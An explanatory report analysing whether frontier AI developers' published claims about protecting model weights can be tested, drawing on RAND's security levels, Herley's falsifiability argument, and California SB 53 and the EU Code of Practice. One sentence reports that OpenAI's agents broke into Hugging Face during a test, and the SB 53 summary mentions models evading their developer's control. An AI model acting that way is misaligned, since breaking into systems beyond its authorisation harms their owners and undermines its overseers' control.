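# Can frontier AI developers' published statements about model-weight security be checked?

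## What developers publish about protecting model weights

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model acquires in training, and nearly everything the model can do depends on them. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. Some companies let anyone download their weights, but the developers of most of the strongest models keep theirs in data centres and sell access through an app or a programming interface.

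Since 2023, frontier AI developers have published frameworks that describe how they manage the most severe risks from their models, including how they guard against theft of the weights. Some frameworks are voluntary, and others are written to comply with a California statute, SB 53, or the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. People outside a developer can seldom check whether the security statements in its framework are true.

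### Why a stolen copy is a lasting loss

Copying a model takes far less work than making one. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is about one terabyte, which fits on a single portable drive. A thief would still need a cluster of suitable chips to run it, but could buy or rent them.

A thief copies the weights and leaves the original in place, so the developer may never learn of the theft unless its logs record the transfer. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy, and even if police seized one, nobody could show that no others existed. On its own servers, a developer can close an abusive customer's account, block requests for help with a biological weapon, or withdraw the model. None of these controls work on a copy running on someone else's machines. The thief can retrain that copy until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and can pass it on.

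Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats theft of model weights as a separate route to harm. Product filters can reduce the risk from use of a model but not from theft of its weights. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the policy recommends that developers present a strong argument that neither use of their products nor theft of their weights makes a catastrophe significantly more likely.

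### Why outsiders depend on the developer's word

A model gives customers the same answers whether its weights are kept behind strong controls or on an engineer's laptop. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights that the research organisation FAR.AI put online, said developers sometimes still kept weights on their researchers' own hardware, but expected this to become less common.

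Developers have a fair reason to withhold details, since a full account of their defences would help an attacker plan. They also have a commercial reason to sound secure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, called for outside audits or at least the results of test attacks, and noted that OpenAI had previously declined to disclose its security incidents.

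A recent announcement from Anthropic gave outsiders little to go on. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed training its next model by six weeks, partly to improve security. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reported that the company had set up restricted computing environments to make its most sensitive weights harder to steal, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* described the new computing systems as still being set up. The figure of 18,000 doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many remain.

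*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter piece, asked how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened, since the company is the only source for both the old date and the new one. The piece did give one reason to believe the company's account. In the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors of a delay to harden its weights against theft, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This is a reasonable inference from incentives, but it doesn't involve any inspection of the weights.

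The fullest plain list of protections from a developer may be the one Anthropic published in October 2024 as a plan for its next tier of safeguards. Before getting access to weights, staff would have to give a reason, confirm with a hardware device and get a colleague's approval. Their access would be temporary and carry only the permissions the task needed. Researchers would get tools that let them work without touching the weights directly, and fake weights would serve as bait for intruders. Anthropic called these descriptions non-binding and kept them general to avoid weakening its defences.

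### How the frameworks arose

Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI followed on 18 December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, days before the AI Seoul Summit. At the summit, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to evaluate their models for severe risks and put the necessary safeguards in place. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. When METR updated the comparison on 9 December 2025, its list had grown to twelve developers, including Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

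Before the EU Code and California's SB 53, companies wrote safety frameworks because they chose to or because they had promised to at Seoul. The EU Code, published in July 2025, gave providers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish how they try to prevent severe harm. Anthropic published its compliance plan on 19 December 2025 and was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In its own announcement, Anthropic also proposed a federal rule that would make it explicitly illegal for a developer to lie about following its framework.

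Anthropic and OpenAI now each address legal requirements in a document separate from their own safety frameworks. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and covers SB 53 in a separate document. OpenAI (2026) kept its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law, as the foundation when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. The new document serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its safety and security framework under the EU Code. To hold a company to a statement about weights, a reader therefore has to know which document it comes from.

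A small edit can change what a company has committed to, so it also matters which version of a policy is being checked. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic amended a footnote to widen the group of insiders (people with legitimate access, such as employees and contractors) whom its security standard did not require it to stop. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions, five of them between February and July 2026.

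The table lists the main documents. For Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, the date is when METR published its list, three weeks before SB 53 took effect, so any of the four may since have added or replaced a document.

| Developer | Document | Kind | Version and date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Voluntary | 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
| Anthropic | SB 53 compliance framework | Compliance | First published 19 December 2025 |
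| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Voluntary | 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Voluntary | 2, 15 April 2025 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | Compliance (SB 53 and EU Code) | 28 May 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Voluntary | On METR's list, 9 December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Voluntary | On METR's list, 9 December 2025 |
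| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Voluntary | On METR's list, 9 December 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | On METR's list, 9 December 2025 |

The April 2025 entry for OpenAI may become outdated. On 18 August 2026, a month after its agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI's models were approaching or reaching the framework's "critical" thresholds, and that the text dated mostly from 2023.

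Statements about weights also appear outside the frameworks. Anthropic now issues periodic, partly redacted Risk Reports, and the contents list of its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section headed "Model weight security". The section is less than a page long, since it and the next one both begin on page 82.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

A claim that model weights are secure means little unless it specifies which attackers they are secure against. The usual reference for this is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights and estimates how feasible each one is for different kinds of attacker. It also defines five security levels and recommends preliminary benchmarks for them, according to a summary of the same title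 by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

The report uses two matching scales. Operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) grades attackers by their means, and security level (SL1 to SL5) grades developers by the attackers they can probably stop. A developer at SL3 should withstand attackers up to OC3. The examples below are illustrations and do not come from RAND.

| Step | Attackers that the defences should stop | Plain example |
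| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 / OC1 | Amateurs | A student spends a weekend trying leaked passwords on the company's login page |
| SL2 / OC2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | A hacker sends the same fraudulent e-mail to staff at hundreds of firms and moves on if nobody bites |
| SL3 / OC3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders | A gang works on one developer for months, or pays an engineer to carry out a copy |
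| SL4 / OC4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations | An intelligence service attacks the developer as one target among many, through a software flaw that nobody else knows |
| SL5 / OC5 | The most capable states, when the target is a top priority | The same service makes these weights its chief aim and commits years, its best tools and recruited staff |

Even the highest security level, SL5, does not guarantee security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to turn that level into requirements for data centres, defines it as a posture that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. A security level is therefore a claim about probable outcomes, which is much harder to check than whether specific security measures are in place.

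RAND's later work has built on the 2024 scale for weights without replacing it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the scale to research ideas, which are harder to guard because a person can pass one on in a short conversation. It lists 44 attack vectors and defines its own five levels. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* gives an idea of how inconvenient SL5 would be. It proposes purpose-built facilities with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, and accepts limited connectivity and fixed software as tradeoffs.

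Developers cite the lower and middle levels of RAND's scale. The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis published on Substack, this level consists of RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. RAND's SL3 addresses roughly the same attackers, so Security Level 2+ covers part of the gap between SL2 and SL3, though Google DeepMind does not claim that it meets SL3.

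Anthropic names SL4, but in a particular place. Its policy has one column for the company's own plans and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it cannot promise to follow the second on its own. "Roughly in line with RAND SL4" stands in the industry column, for models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons and for models that could automate AI research. For the weapons models, the company's own column promises protections at least as strong as its present "ASL-3" ones. (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's own scale. ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are different things in spite of the similar names.)

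### Two statements compared

One developer might write "we use appropriate measures to protect our weights" and another might write "no one person can copy our weights". OpenAI made a statement like the first in its 2023 beta framework, where it committed to ensuring that security was "appropriately tailored" to models with a high or critical level of risk.

No discovery could clearly show the first statement false as long as nobody has defined what counts as appropriate. If the weights were stolen, the developer could reply that its measures suited the risk as it appeared at the time. It could also explain a missing standard safeguard by saying that others made up for it.

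The second statement is false if one engineer, acting alone, gets a full copy of the weights out. It doesn't specify whether "no one person" includes the cloud provider's administrators, or whether an engineer who uses a colleague's stolen password counts as one person. Once the developer settles those points, an employee with the right access or an attacker hired by the company could test the statement, but an outside journalist could not.

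## What observation would show a security statement false

One person copying the weights alone would refute the statement "no one person can copy our weights", but no single observation could confirm it. If an engineer tries and fails, a colleague may still know another route, and a defence that holds this year may fail next year. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), the computer scientist Cormac Herley makes this argument about computer security in general.

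### Herley's asymmetry

Herley divides the ways of protecting something into those that will avoid a bad outcome and those that won't. Observation can show that a password failed, but never that it is secure. If a thief guesses the password on a bank account, the owner knows that it wasn't good enough. If nobody guesses it for a year, the owner knows much less, because the password has to work in future years too, and perhaps no thief has tried yet.

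Warnings have the opposite weakness, because without a deadline they can be confirmed but not refuted. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't refute a warning that a thief will guess it. A critic's prediction that a developer will lose its weights can't be shown false either, unless it includes a date.

If a developer claims that its security measures are sufficient to prevent theft of its weights, one theft refutes the claim. If a consultant claims that a measure is necessary, such as a hardware key for every employee, refuting the claim would require finding a developer that is secure without it. Nobody can observe that a developer is secure, so the consultant's claim can't be refuted. Herley concludes that defences only accumulate, because a new attack can justify adding a measure but no observation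 can justify removing one. At the extreme, the advice to use a different random password for every account would require a person with 100 accounts to memorise 4,525 random bits.

Claims of improvement are also hard to refute. If nobody steals the weights before or after a developer strengthens its security, the record is the same whether or not the change helped. The change may still be useful. Herley compares ships with and without lifeboats, whose passengers have the same experience unless the ship sinks. He proposes stating the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. If those conditions arise and the outcomes are no better, the claim was wrong.

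Herley assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs, and grants that otherwise every statement about outcomes is unfalsifiable. That assumption holds less well for model weights than for bank accounts. The owner of an emptied account will notice, but a developer whose weights were copied still has them and may not notice the theft. Nevo and colleagues write that most advanced intruders persist for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts they interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A theft would therefore show a developer's claim to be false, but the public, and even the developer, might never learn of it.

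### Stated attackers and formal proofs

One objection to Herley is that security comes in degrees. A reader made it in the comments on Schneier on Security's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), arguing that the useful question is "insecure to whom, your neighbor or the NSA?"

A security statement is easier to check if it names the attacker. Herley accepts that people can observe whether a system meets a defined goal, though they can't observe that it will stay safe. For example, a developer could claim that its defences withstand ten skilled people working for three months without inside help, then hire ten such people to try. The goal may still leave out attacks that matter, since a real attacker may use a method that nobody listed.

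Some attackers are too strong to imitate in a test. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes its adversary in unusual detail, as an operation comparable to 1,000 leading experts who spend years on the task with a budget of up to $1 billion. A claim to stop that operation is precise, but no developer can hire such an operation to test it.

A developer can also make a claim testable by stating a quantity instead of a verdict such as "secure". *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes to increase the time needed to copy the weights out covertly from minutes and hours to days and years. For example, if a data centre's only outgoing connection is limited to one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte model takes about eleven and a half days to copy out, and an engineer can measure whether the limit works. That measurement covers only the connection, not the theft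 of weights on a physical drive.

Researchers have also tried to measure attackers' effort directly. *Conference Report*, an account of a 1996 meeting on computer assurance, describes an experiment in which students had to breach a system. The times between breaches seemed to follow an exponential distribution with an average of four hours. This measures security only for that system against those students.

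Herley and van Oorschot argue in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that a formal proof covers a mathematical system, and that only observation can show whether the real system matches it. The paper is replying to some cryptographers who argue that only a mathematical model can show an attack to be infeasible, because no measurement can. Herley and van Oorschot cite an attack on SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Researchers had already proved a variant of SSH secure, but their model ignored differences in how real software reports errors, and attackers could use those differences to extract information bit by bit.

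Similarly, in the contest that produced the Advanced Encryption Standard, the designers of the DFC cipher offered proofs that it resisted certain attacks, according to *Status Report on the First Round*. Other researchers then used attacks the proofs didn't cover against reduced versions of the cipher. The designers conceded that provable security was no "panacea outside its domain of applicability", but maintained that it added value.

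Herley and van Oorschot value a proof because it "concentrates doubt on the assumptions", so a reader who trusts the mathematics can spend all their effort on whether the assumptions hold. RAND's proposed high-security data centres rely on formally verified protocols between their separate parts. Formal verification could show that a protocol lets through only what its designers allowed, but it couldn't rule out a technician taking a bribe.

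*Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories advance through refutation, and Imre Lakatos, who held the same of mathematical theorems. On this view, people should treat a security claim as a conjecture, search for counterexamples and revise the claim when they find one. This works only if the claim is precise enough for a counterexample to refute it, and if someone outside the developer learns of that counterexample.

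### Five kinds of statement

In software engineering, an assurance case is a structured argument that a system has some property. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* defines a claim in such a case as an assertion that people can judge true or false and support with objective evidence. Developers make five kinds of statements about weight security, and not all of them meet that definition.

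A control statement reports that a particular safeguard is in place, such as "we encrypt every stored copy of our weights". One unencrypted copy would show it false, and an engineer with access to the storage could find it. Confirming the statement takes more work, because someone has to locate every copy first. A missed copy could matter, since Nevo and colleagues list extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among their routes of attack. Even a true control statement doesn't establish that the weights are safe, because encryption, for example, doesn't stop an intruder who has stolen the key.

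An outcome statement is a claim that the safeguards together withstand some class of attacker. A theft by such an attacker or a successful test attack by people with similar means counts against it. Readers care most about this kind of statement because it concerns the harm itself, but it's also the hardest to check.

A process statement describes something a developer does, such as "an outside firm attacks our systems every year". A year without such a test would show the statement false, and the developer's staff and the firm would know. The statement can be true while security is poor, if the firm had two days for the work or the developer ignored its findings.

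Statements of intention, such as "we aim to reach a higher level of security", describe the developer's state of mind. Missing the target doesn't make such a statement false, because the developer may have sincerely meant to reach it. Only evidence about the intention itself, such as a budget that never included the work, could show it false. By contrast, "we will do it by 30 June" is a commitment, which the developer has broken if the work isn't done by that date.

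When a security statement cites a standard, what would show it false depends on the standard's text and on the verb the statement uses. If a developer says it "implements" NIST SP 800-171, a US government catalogue of security requirements, an assessor can refute the statement by finding one requirement unmet, but no number of unmet requirements would refute a statement that its practices are "informed by" the catalogue. Some standards define their levels by the attackers they stop, and citing one of those levels is an outcome statement, because it claims that those attackers would be stopped.

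A sentence often contains more than one kind of statement. "We encrypt our weights so that criminals cannot steal them" combines a control statement with an outcome statement, and an inspector who confirms the encryption has checked only the control statement.

### Four steps from public to nobody

For a reader outside the company, the kind of statement matters less than who could show it false. The grid below sorts statements on that basis, placing each on the highest step its wording allows. The examples are illustrative.

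| Step | What it would take to show the statement false | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Checkable by the public | Published material, or its absence on the promised date | "By 31 March each year we publish the results of an outside test attack" |
| 2. Checkable by an insider, auditor or regulator | Access to the developer's systems, records or staff | "Every export of weights needs the approval of two people" |
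| 3. Falsified only by a theft that comes to light | A theft, and somebody who discovers and reports it | "Not even the most capable state can steal our weights" |
| 4. Falsifiable by nobody | Nothing, because every possible observation is consistent with it | "We protect our weights with appropriate measures" |

Outcome statements can be on step 2 or step 3. "Our defences stop criminal gangs" is on step 3 if only a real theft would count against it. It moves up to step 2 if the developer says in advance what sort of test attack it would accept as a refutation, because an auditor could then arrange such an attack.

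The grid doesn't measure whether a statement is true or important. A developer could fill a document with step 1 statements by promising only trivial publications, and a vague step 4 statement may describe excellent security. A person with access could check a step 2 statement, but may not have done so, and outsiders would still depend on that person being willing and free to report what they found.

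### Hedges that lower a statement

Herley and van Oorschot illustrate vagueness with an old joke, the claim that no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge. Every Scotsman who skips the sugar supports it, and anyone who takes sugar turns out not to be a true one. Hedges in security statements give a developer similar room. These are the common ones:

- Undefined adjectives, such as "appropriate", "robust" or "industry-leading". An auditor can describe the encryption that a developer uses, but can't show that it isn't robust until somebody says what robust means. This takes a control statement from step 2 to step 4.
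- "May include". A developer that uses no hardware keys at all can truthfully write that its safeguards "may include hardware keys".
- "Designed to". A theft shows that the design failed, but the designers may still have meant it to succeed. An outcome statement becomes a statement about purpose, which only internal documents could contradict.
- Discretion clauses, such as "where we judge it feasible" or "or equivalent measures". An inspector who finds a safeguard missing would also have to show that the developer never made the judgement, or that no substitute was equivalent.
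- Unnamed attackers. "Secured against theft" could refer to a bored student or a foreign intelligence service, and after a theft the developer can reply that it never meant to stop that attacker. Herley gives the phrase "a sufficiently motivated attacker" as a condition so elastic that nobody can show it was met.
- Missing dates. If a developer "will introduce" two-person approval, there is no day on which the promise is broken.
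- Unstated coverage. "We encrypt our weights" may leave out older models, copies that researchers made for experiments, or copies at a cloud partner. Someone who finds an unencrypted copy can't tell whether the statement covered it.

Some security claims in other fields also fail to specify an attacker. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy*, an audit of schemes that derive encryption keys from biological data, examined 24 security claims in 12 studies. It rated 14 as unsupported and the other 10 as partially supported. A recurring reason was the lack of any attacker model.

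Some hedging is justified, because no developer can foresee every attack. "Designed to stop" may be more accurate than "stops". But a developer can express uncertainty and still make a claim that can be tested, for example by naming the attackers it is unsure it can stop. Calling a measure a "best practice" or a "recommendation" gives readers nothing to test, and in Herley's view it amounts to making no claim at all.

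### What failed attacks and quiet years can show

Developers often support outcome statements with evidence that nothing went wrong, such as testers failing to break in or nobody noticing a theft. This evidence gives some support, and simple arithmetic shows how much. The figures in both examples are illustrative and don't describe any real developer.

Suppose that ten teams each make one attempt to copy a developer's weights, and all ten fail. If every attempt had the same chance p of succeeding, and no attempt affected another, the chance of ten failures in a row would be (1 − p) to the power 10. Setting this equal to 5% gives

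p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

At 95% confidence, ten failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to about 26% per attempt. An attacker with that rate who tried five times would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Nevo and colleagues note that each of their feasibility scores also describes a single operation, so the chance that at least one succeeds rises with the number of attempts. The developer would need 59 failures in a row to bring the upper limit below 5% per attempt, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

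Real tests seldom satisfy the two assumptions. A team that tries ten times learns as it goes, and the developer may repair weaknesses between attempts. Testers also work within the law, and they don't threaten an engineer's family or spend two years getting a recruit hired. The 26% therefore applies only to attackers who resemble the testers, and the rate for less scrupulous attackers could be higher.

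The other example concerns how much a developer can conclude from seeing no sign of theft. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has stolen a developer's weights, and a 60% chance that the developer would notice a theft. Out of 1,000 developers in this position, 100 have had their weights stolen, and 40 of those don't notice. If there are no false alarms, the other 900 also see no sign of theft. So 940 developers see no sign of theft, and 40 of them, or about 4.3%, have had their weights stolen.

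If the chance of a theft was 10% beforehand and the developer had a 60% chance of detecting one, noticing nothing lowers the probability of a theft to 4.3%. With a 95% chance of detection it would fall to about 0.6%, and with a 10% chance only to 9.1%. The statement "We have no evidence that anyone has stolen our weights" can be true of a developer with excellent logs or one with no logs, so readers can't judge how much it means without knowing how likely the developer was to detect a theft. An auditor could estimate the detection rate by having testers copy a decoy file many times and counting the alarms.

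### "Our security meets SL3"

On RAND's scale, "Our security meets SL3" is a claim about the outcome of an attack, not a test result. Nevo and colleagues define an SL3 system as one that "can likely thwart" attackers in category OC3.

If OC3 attackers fail, the statement gains limited support. RAND puts no number on "likely", but if it meant stopping at least 80% of attempts, for example, ten failed attacks wouldn't be enough to establish it, because they are consistent with a success rate as high as 26%. Establishing the 80% figure would take 14 failures in a row, again assuming that attempts are independent and similar.

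Those assumptions fit OC3 badly. The category includes criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees, and Nevo and colleagues acknowledge that defending against these groups requires measures that only partly overlap. A hired team's failure to break in from outside shows very little about whether an engineer who already has a login could steal the weights.

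One successful theft by an OC3 attacker wouldn't clearly show the statement false, because a defence that stops 80% of attempts lets one in five through. Two thefts in two independent attempts would be stronger evidence, since such a defence would fail both times only 4% of the time. Thefts are rare and often secret, so nobody is likely to collect many cases. The developer could also reply that the thief belonged to OC4, the next category up, and that it never claimed to stop such attackers. Outsiders would find that hard to dispute, since they seldom know how much money and skill an attacker had.

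On the grid, "meets SL3" is on step 3 at best. It falls to step 4 if the developer treats every theft as either an exception that "likely" allows or the work of a stronger attacker than SL3 covers.

RAND's benchmark for SL3, by contrast, is a list of measures, including approval by more than one person for sensitive access, decoys for intruders, a programme against insider threats and two independent layers of security. A developer that says "We have every measure in the SL3 benchmark" is making a set of control and process statements, which an auditor could refute by finding one measure missing. Most of the list therefore belongs on step 2, though a few entries, such as "general increased capacity" for the security team, are too loose to belong there.

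A developer could implement every measure listed for a security level and still fall short of that level, because the lists rest on expert judgement. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, asked how feasible each attack was for each category of attacker, and chose the measures in further rounds of consultation. They describe the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expect to correct them. The later *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has the same gap, since it leaves open whether private companies that follow its personnel rules can vet their staff well enough without government help.

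If an auditor finds that a developer has no decoys, that refutes its claim to have every measure on the list. It doesn't refute a claim to meet SL3, because that would require showing that decoys are necessary, which by Herley's argument no observation can test. A developer can also have every measure on the list and still lose its weights to a gang. If it doesn't say which claim it is making, it can respond to a theft by pointing to its controls, and to a missing control by pointing out that nobody has stolen anything.

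## What SB 53 and the EU Code require, and when a security statement is unlawful

California and the European Union both attach legal consequences to a developer's security framework. Under SB 53, developers choose what to write, and the state can penalise them if it is untrue or if they don't follow it. The EU Code prescribes much more of the security itself, but a company that signs it gives the details to a regulator and publishes only a summary.

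### What California requires developers to write

SB 53 places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and whose revenue, including their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. This definition comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act in a database of AI laws.

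The central provision is California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which Public.Law reproduces in full. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten topics. The seventh is its cybersecurity practices "to secure unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

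This duty requires a description but sets no minimum level of security or detail. The section doesn't mention encryption, a RAND level or a limit on how many people may hold a copy of the weights. A developer whose only protection was a locked server room could comply by describing it. Another of the ten topics is how the developer incorporates national and international standards, but the section doesn't require any particular standard.

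In the findings at the start of SB 53, the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The operative text makes publication compulsory but contains no template and leaves the content to the companies, so two developers can comply with documents that nobody could compare line by line. The bill's history helps explain this. The office of its author, Senator Wiener, said that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments", meaning the safety practices that several developers had already designed for themselves.

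The verbs "implement" and "comply with" have more force, because a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework breaks the law, whatever the framework contains. If the framework says that two people must approve every export of weights, one export with a single approval is a violation. If it says that the developer applies appropriate access controls, it is hard to think of an export that would violate it. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a developer against the more precise sentence, and SB 53 gives developers no benefit for being precise.

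Developers may also lawfully change their promises, including by lowering a security commitment. They must review the framework at least once a year, and if they make a "material modification" they have 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. The public may therefore learn of a change up to a month later. The act doesn't define "material", so it would be hard to classify a short edit that changes the meaning a good deal, like the footnote with which Anthropic widened its exception for insiders in 2025.

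### Which weights are "unreleased"

The act defines "model weight" and "deploy" but not "unreleased", and the word has two plausible meanings.

"Unreleased" may describe the weights, which then stay unreleased until the developer lets the public download them, even if millions of people use the model through an app. Or it may describe the model, in which case the duty ends when the developer launches the model. The section gives the second reading some support, since it elsewhere requires developers to publish the "release date of the frontier model", which plainly means its launch date.

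The first reading fits the law's purpose better. A thief gains as much from copying a model on sale as from copying one still in training, and the model on sale is probably stored on more machines. The act also defines "model weight" separately, so it is natural to read "unreleased" as describing the weights. But a developer that wanted to promise less could write a framework that covers only pre-launch models and use the act's wording to defend it.

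The EU Code avoids the problem because companies that sign it commit to keep securing a model until they make its parameters (the Code's word for weights) publicly available for download or securely delete them.

The California clause also covers only "modification or transfer", which leaves out an intruder who runs the model on the developer's own servers without copying or changing the weights.

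### False statements and broken promises

SB 53 contains two bans on false statements. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such a statement about whether they have implemented their framework or comply with it. Both bans cover statements made outside the framework, so a false statement in a blog post or interview could also break the law.

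SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. Theft of the weights is not one of the three. The bans still cover claims about weight security, because the framework is defined as the developer's protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and catastrophic risk includes risks that arise from storing a model.

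The bans don't apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was also "reasonable under the circumstances". An executive who believed a statement but never asked the engineers would have trouble showing that it was reasonable. The separate duty to comply with the framework has no such exception. The table applies the text to some invented cases.

| Wording in the framework | What an investigator finds | Likely result under SB 53 |
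| --- | --- | --- |
| "We encrypt every stored copy of our weights" | One unencrypted copy that a careful search had missed | The statement is probably protected, but the developer has still failed to comply with its framework |
| "We encrypt every stored copy of our weights" | Engineers had told managers about several unencrypted copies before publication | An unlawful statement and a failure to comply |
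| "We will encrypt every stored copy by 30 June" | The work is unfinished in July | A failure to comply. The statement is unlawful only if the developer had no sincere or reasonable expectation of finishing |
| "We protect our weights with appropriate measures" | Several unencrypted copies | Hard to prove either violation |

The law covers misleading statements as well as false ones, so a statement can be unlawful even if nobody could show it to be false. A court could find the hedged phrase "may include hardware keys" misleading if the developer has none, or "we encrypt our weights" misleading if the developer encrypts only some of them.

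It is uncertain how far a court would go, but the best-known American case on security statements suggests that general praise of a company's security is not enough for a fraud claim. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, after Russian state hackers had used one of the company's updates to get into its customers' networks. On 18 July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer, of the federal court in Manhattan, dismissed most of the case. He rejected the claims about press releases, blog posts and podcasts that praised the company's security in general terms, because no reasonable investor would rely on them. He allowed the fraud claim over a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which described specific practices, including access controls and password rules, that the regulator alleged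 were contradicted by internal records. He decided only that these allegations would amount to fraud if true. They were never proved, because the regulator and the defendants agreed to end the case on 20 November 2025, and the regulator cannot bring it again.

SolarWinds was decided under securities law and doesn't bind a California court interpreting SB 53. But both laws prohibit materially misleading statements, and a developer's lawyers would surely cite the ruling. If a court followed it, the statement "we take the security of our weights extremely seriously" would be lawful however bad the security was.

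The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For a company at the $500 million threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The act has no rule for counting violations, so it is unclear whether one false sentence repeated in three documents counts once or three times. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so it provides no fine for a smaller developer that breaks the ban by lying about catastrophic risk.

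Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a law-firm summary, confirms that the act gives private parties no right to sue over noncompliance. A customer or rival who suspects that a claim about weight security is false can only complain to the state.

The Attorney General would usually need someone inside the company to report a problem, and SB 53 gives such people some protection. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that the act protects every employee who reports a violation of it. Staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents are also protected when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation. Both rules cover only employees whose contracts fall under California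 law. A security engineer employed in London, who may be as likely as anyone to notice an unencrypted copy of the weights, would need protection under another law.

### Redactions

A developer may redact the documents it publishes under section 22757.12 where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The published version must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and the developer must keep the unredacted information for five years.

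If a developer publishes "Exports of weights need the approval of [redacted] people," the public learns little, but an investigator who obtained the unredacted file could compare the number with the export logs. The rule requires that developer to explain the redaction and keep the full text. It places neither duty on a developer that makes only a vague claim, such as "we apply strong controls to exports," because that developer has redacted nothing.

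The act doesn't require developers to send the unredacted framework to any state office. The duty to keep it for five years preserves evidence for an investigation, but someone must first have a reason to open one.

### The EU Code's Security Goal

The *Code of Practice* (2025) comes from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence that a provider complies with the AI Act.

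In Commitment 6, signatories promise an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for their models and physical infrastructure, so that the risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft are acceptable. The commitment doesn't apply to a model if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one, so it stops covering some closed models as open models improve.

"Adequate" alone would be as untestable as "appropriate". The Code narrows it by requiring each signatory to define a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its security is meant to stop. Signatories write their own goals, but each goal must include insiders and "non-state external threats". The Code's glossary describes the latter as operations roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on the target, starting with major attack infrastructure of their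 own and no access to the organisation. This is close to RAND's OC3 and specific enough to imitate. A provider, or a regulator with the provider's consent, could hire ten such people for several months and see whether they got the weights.

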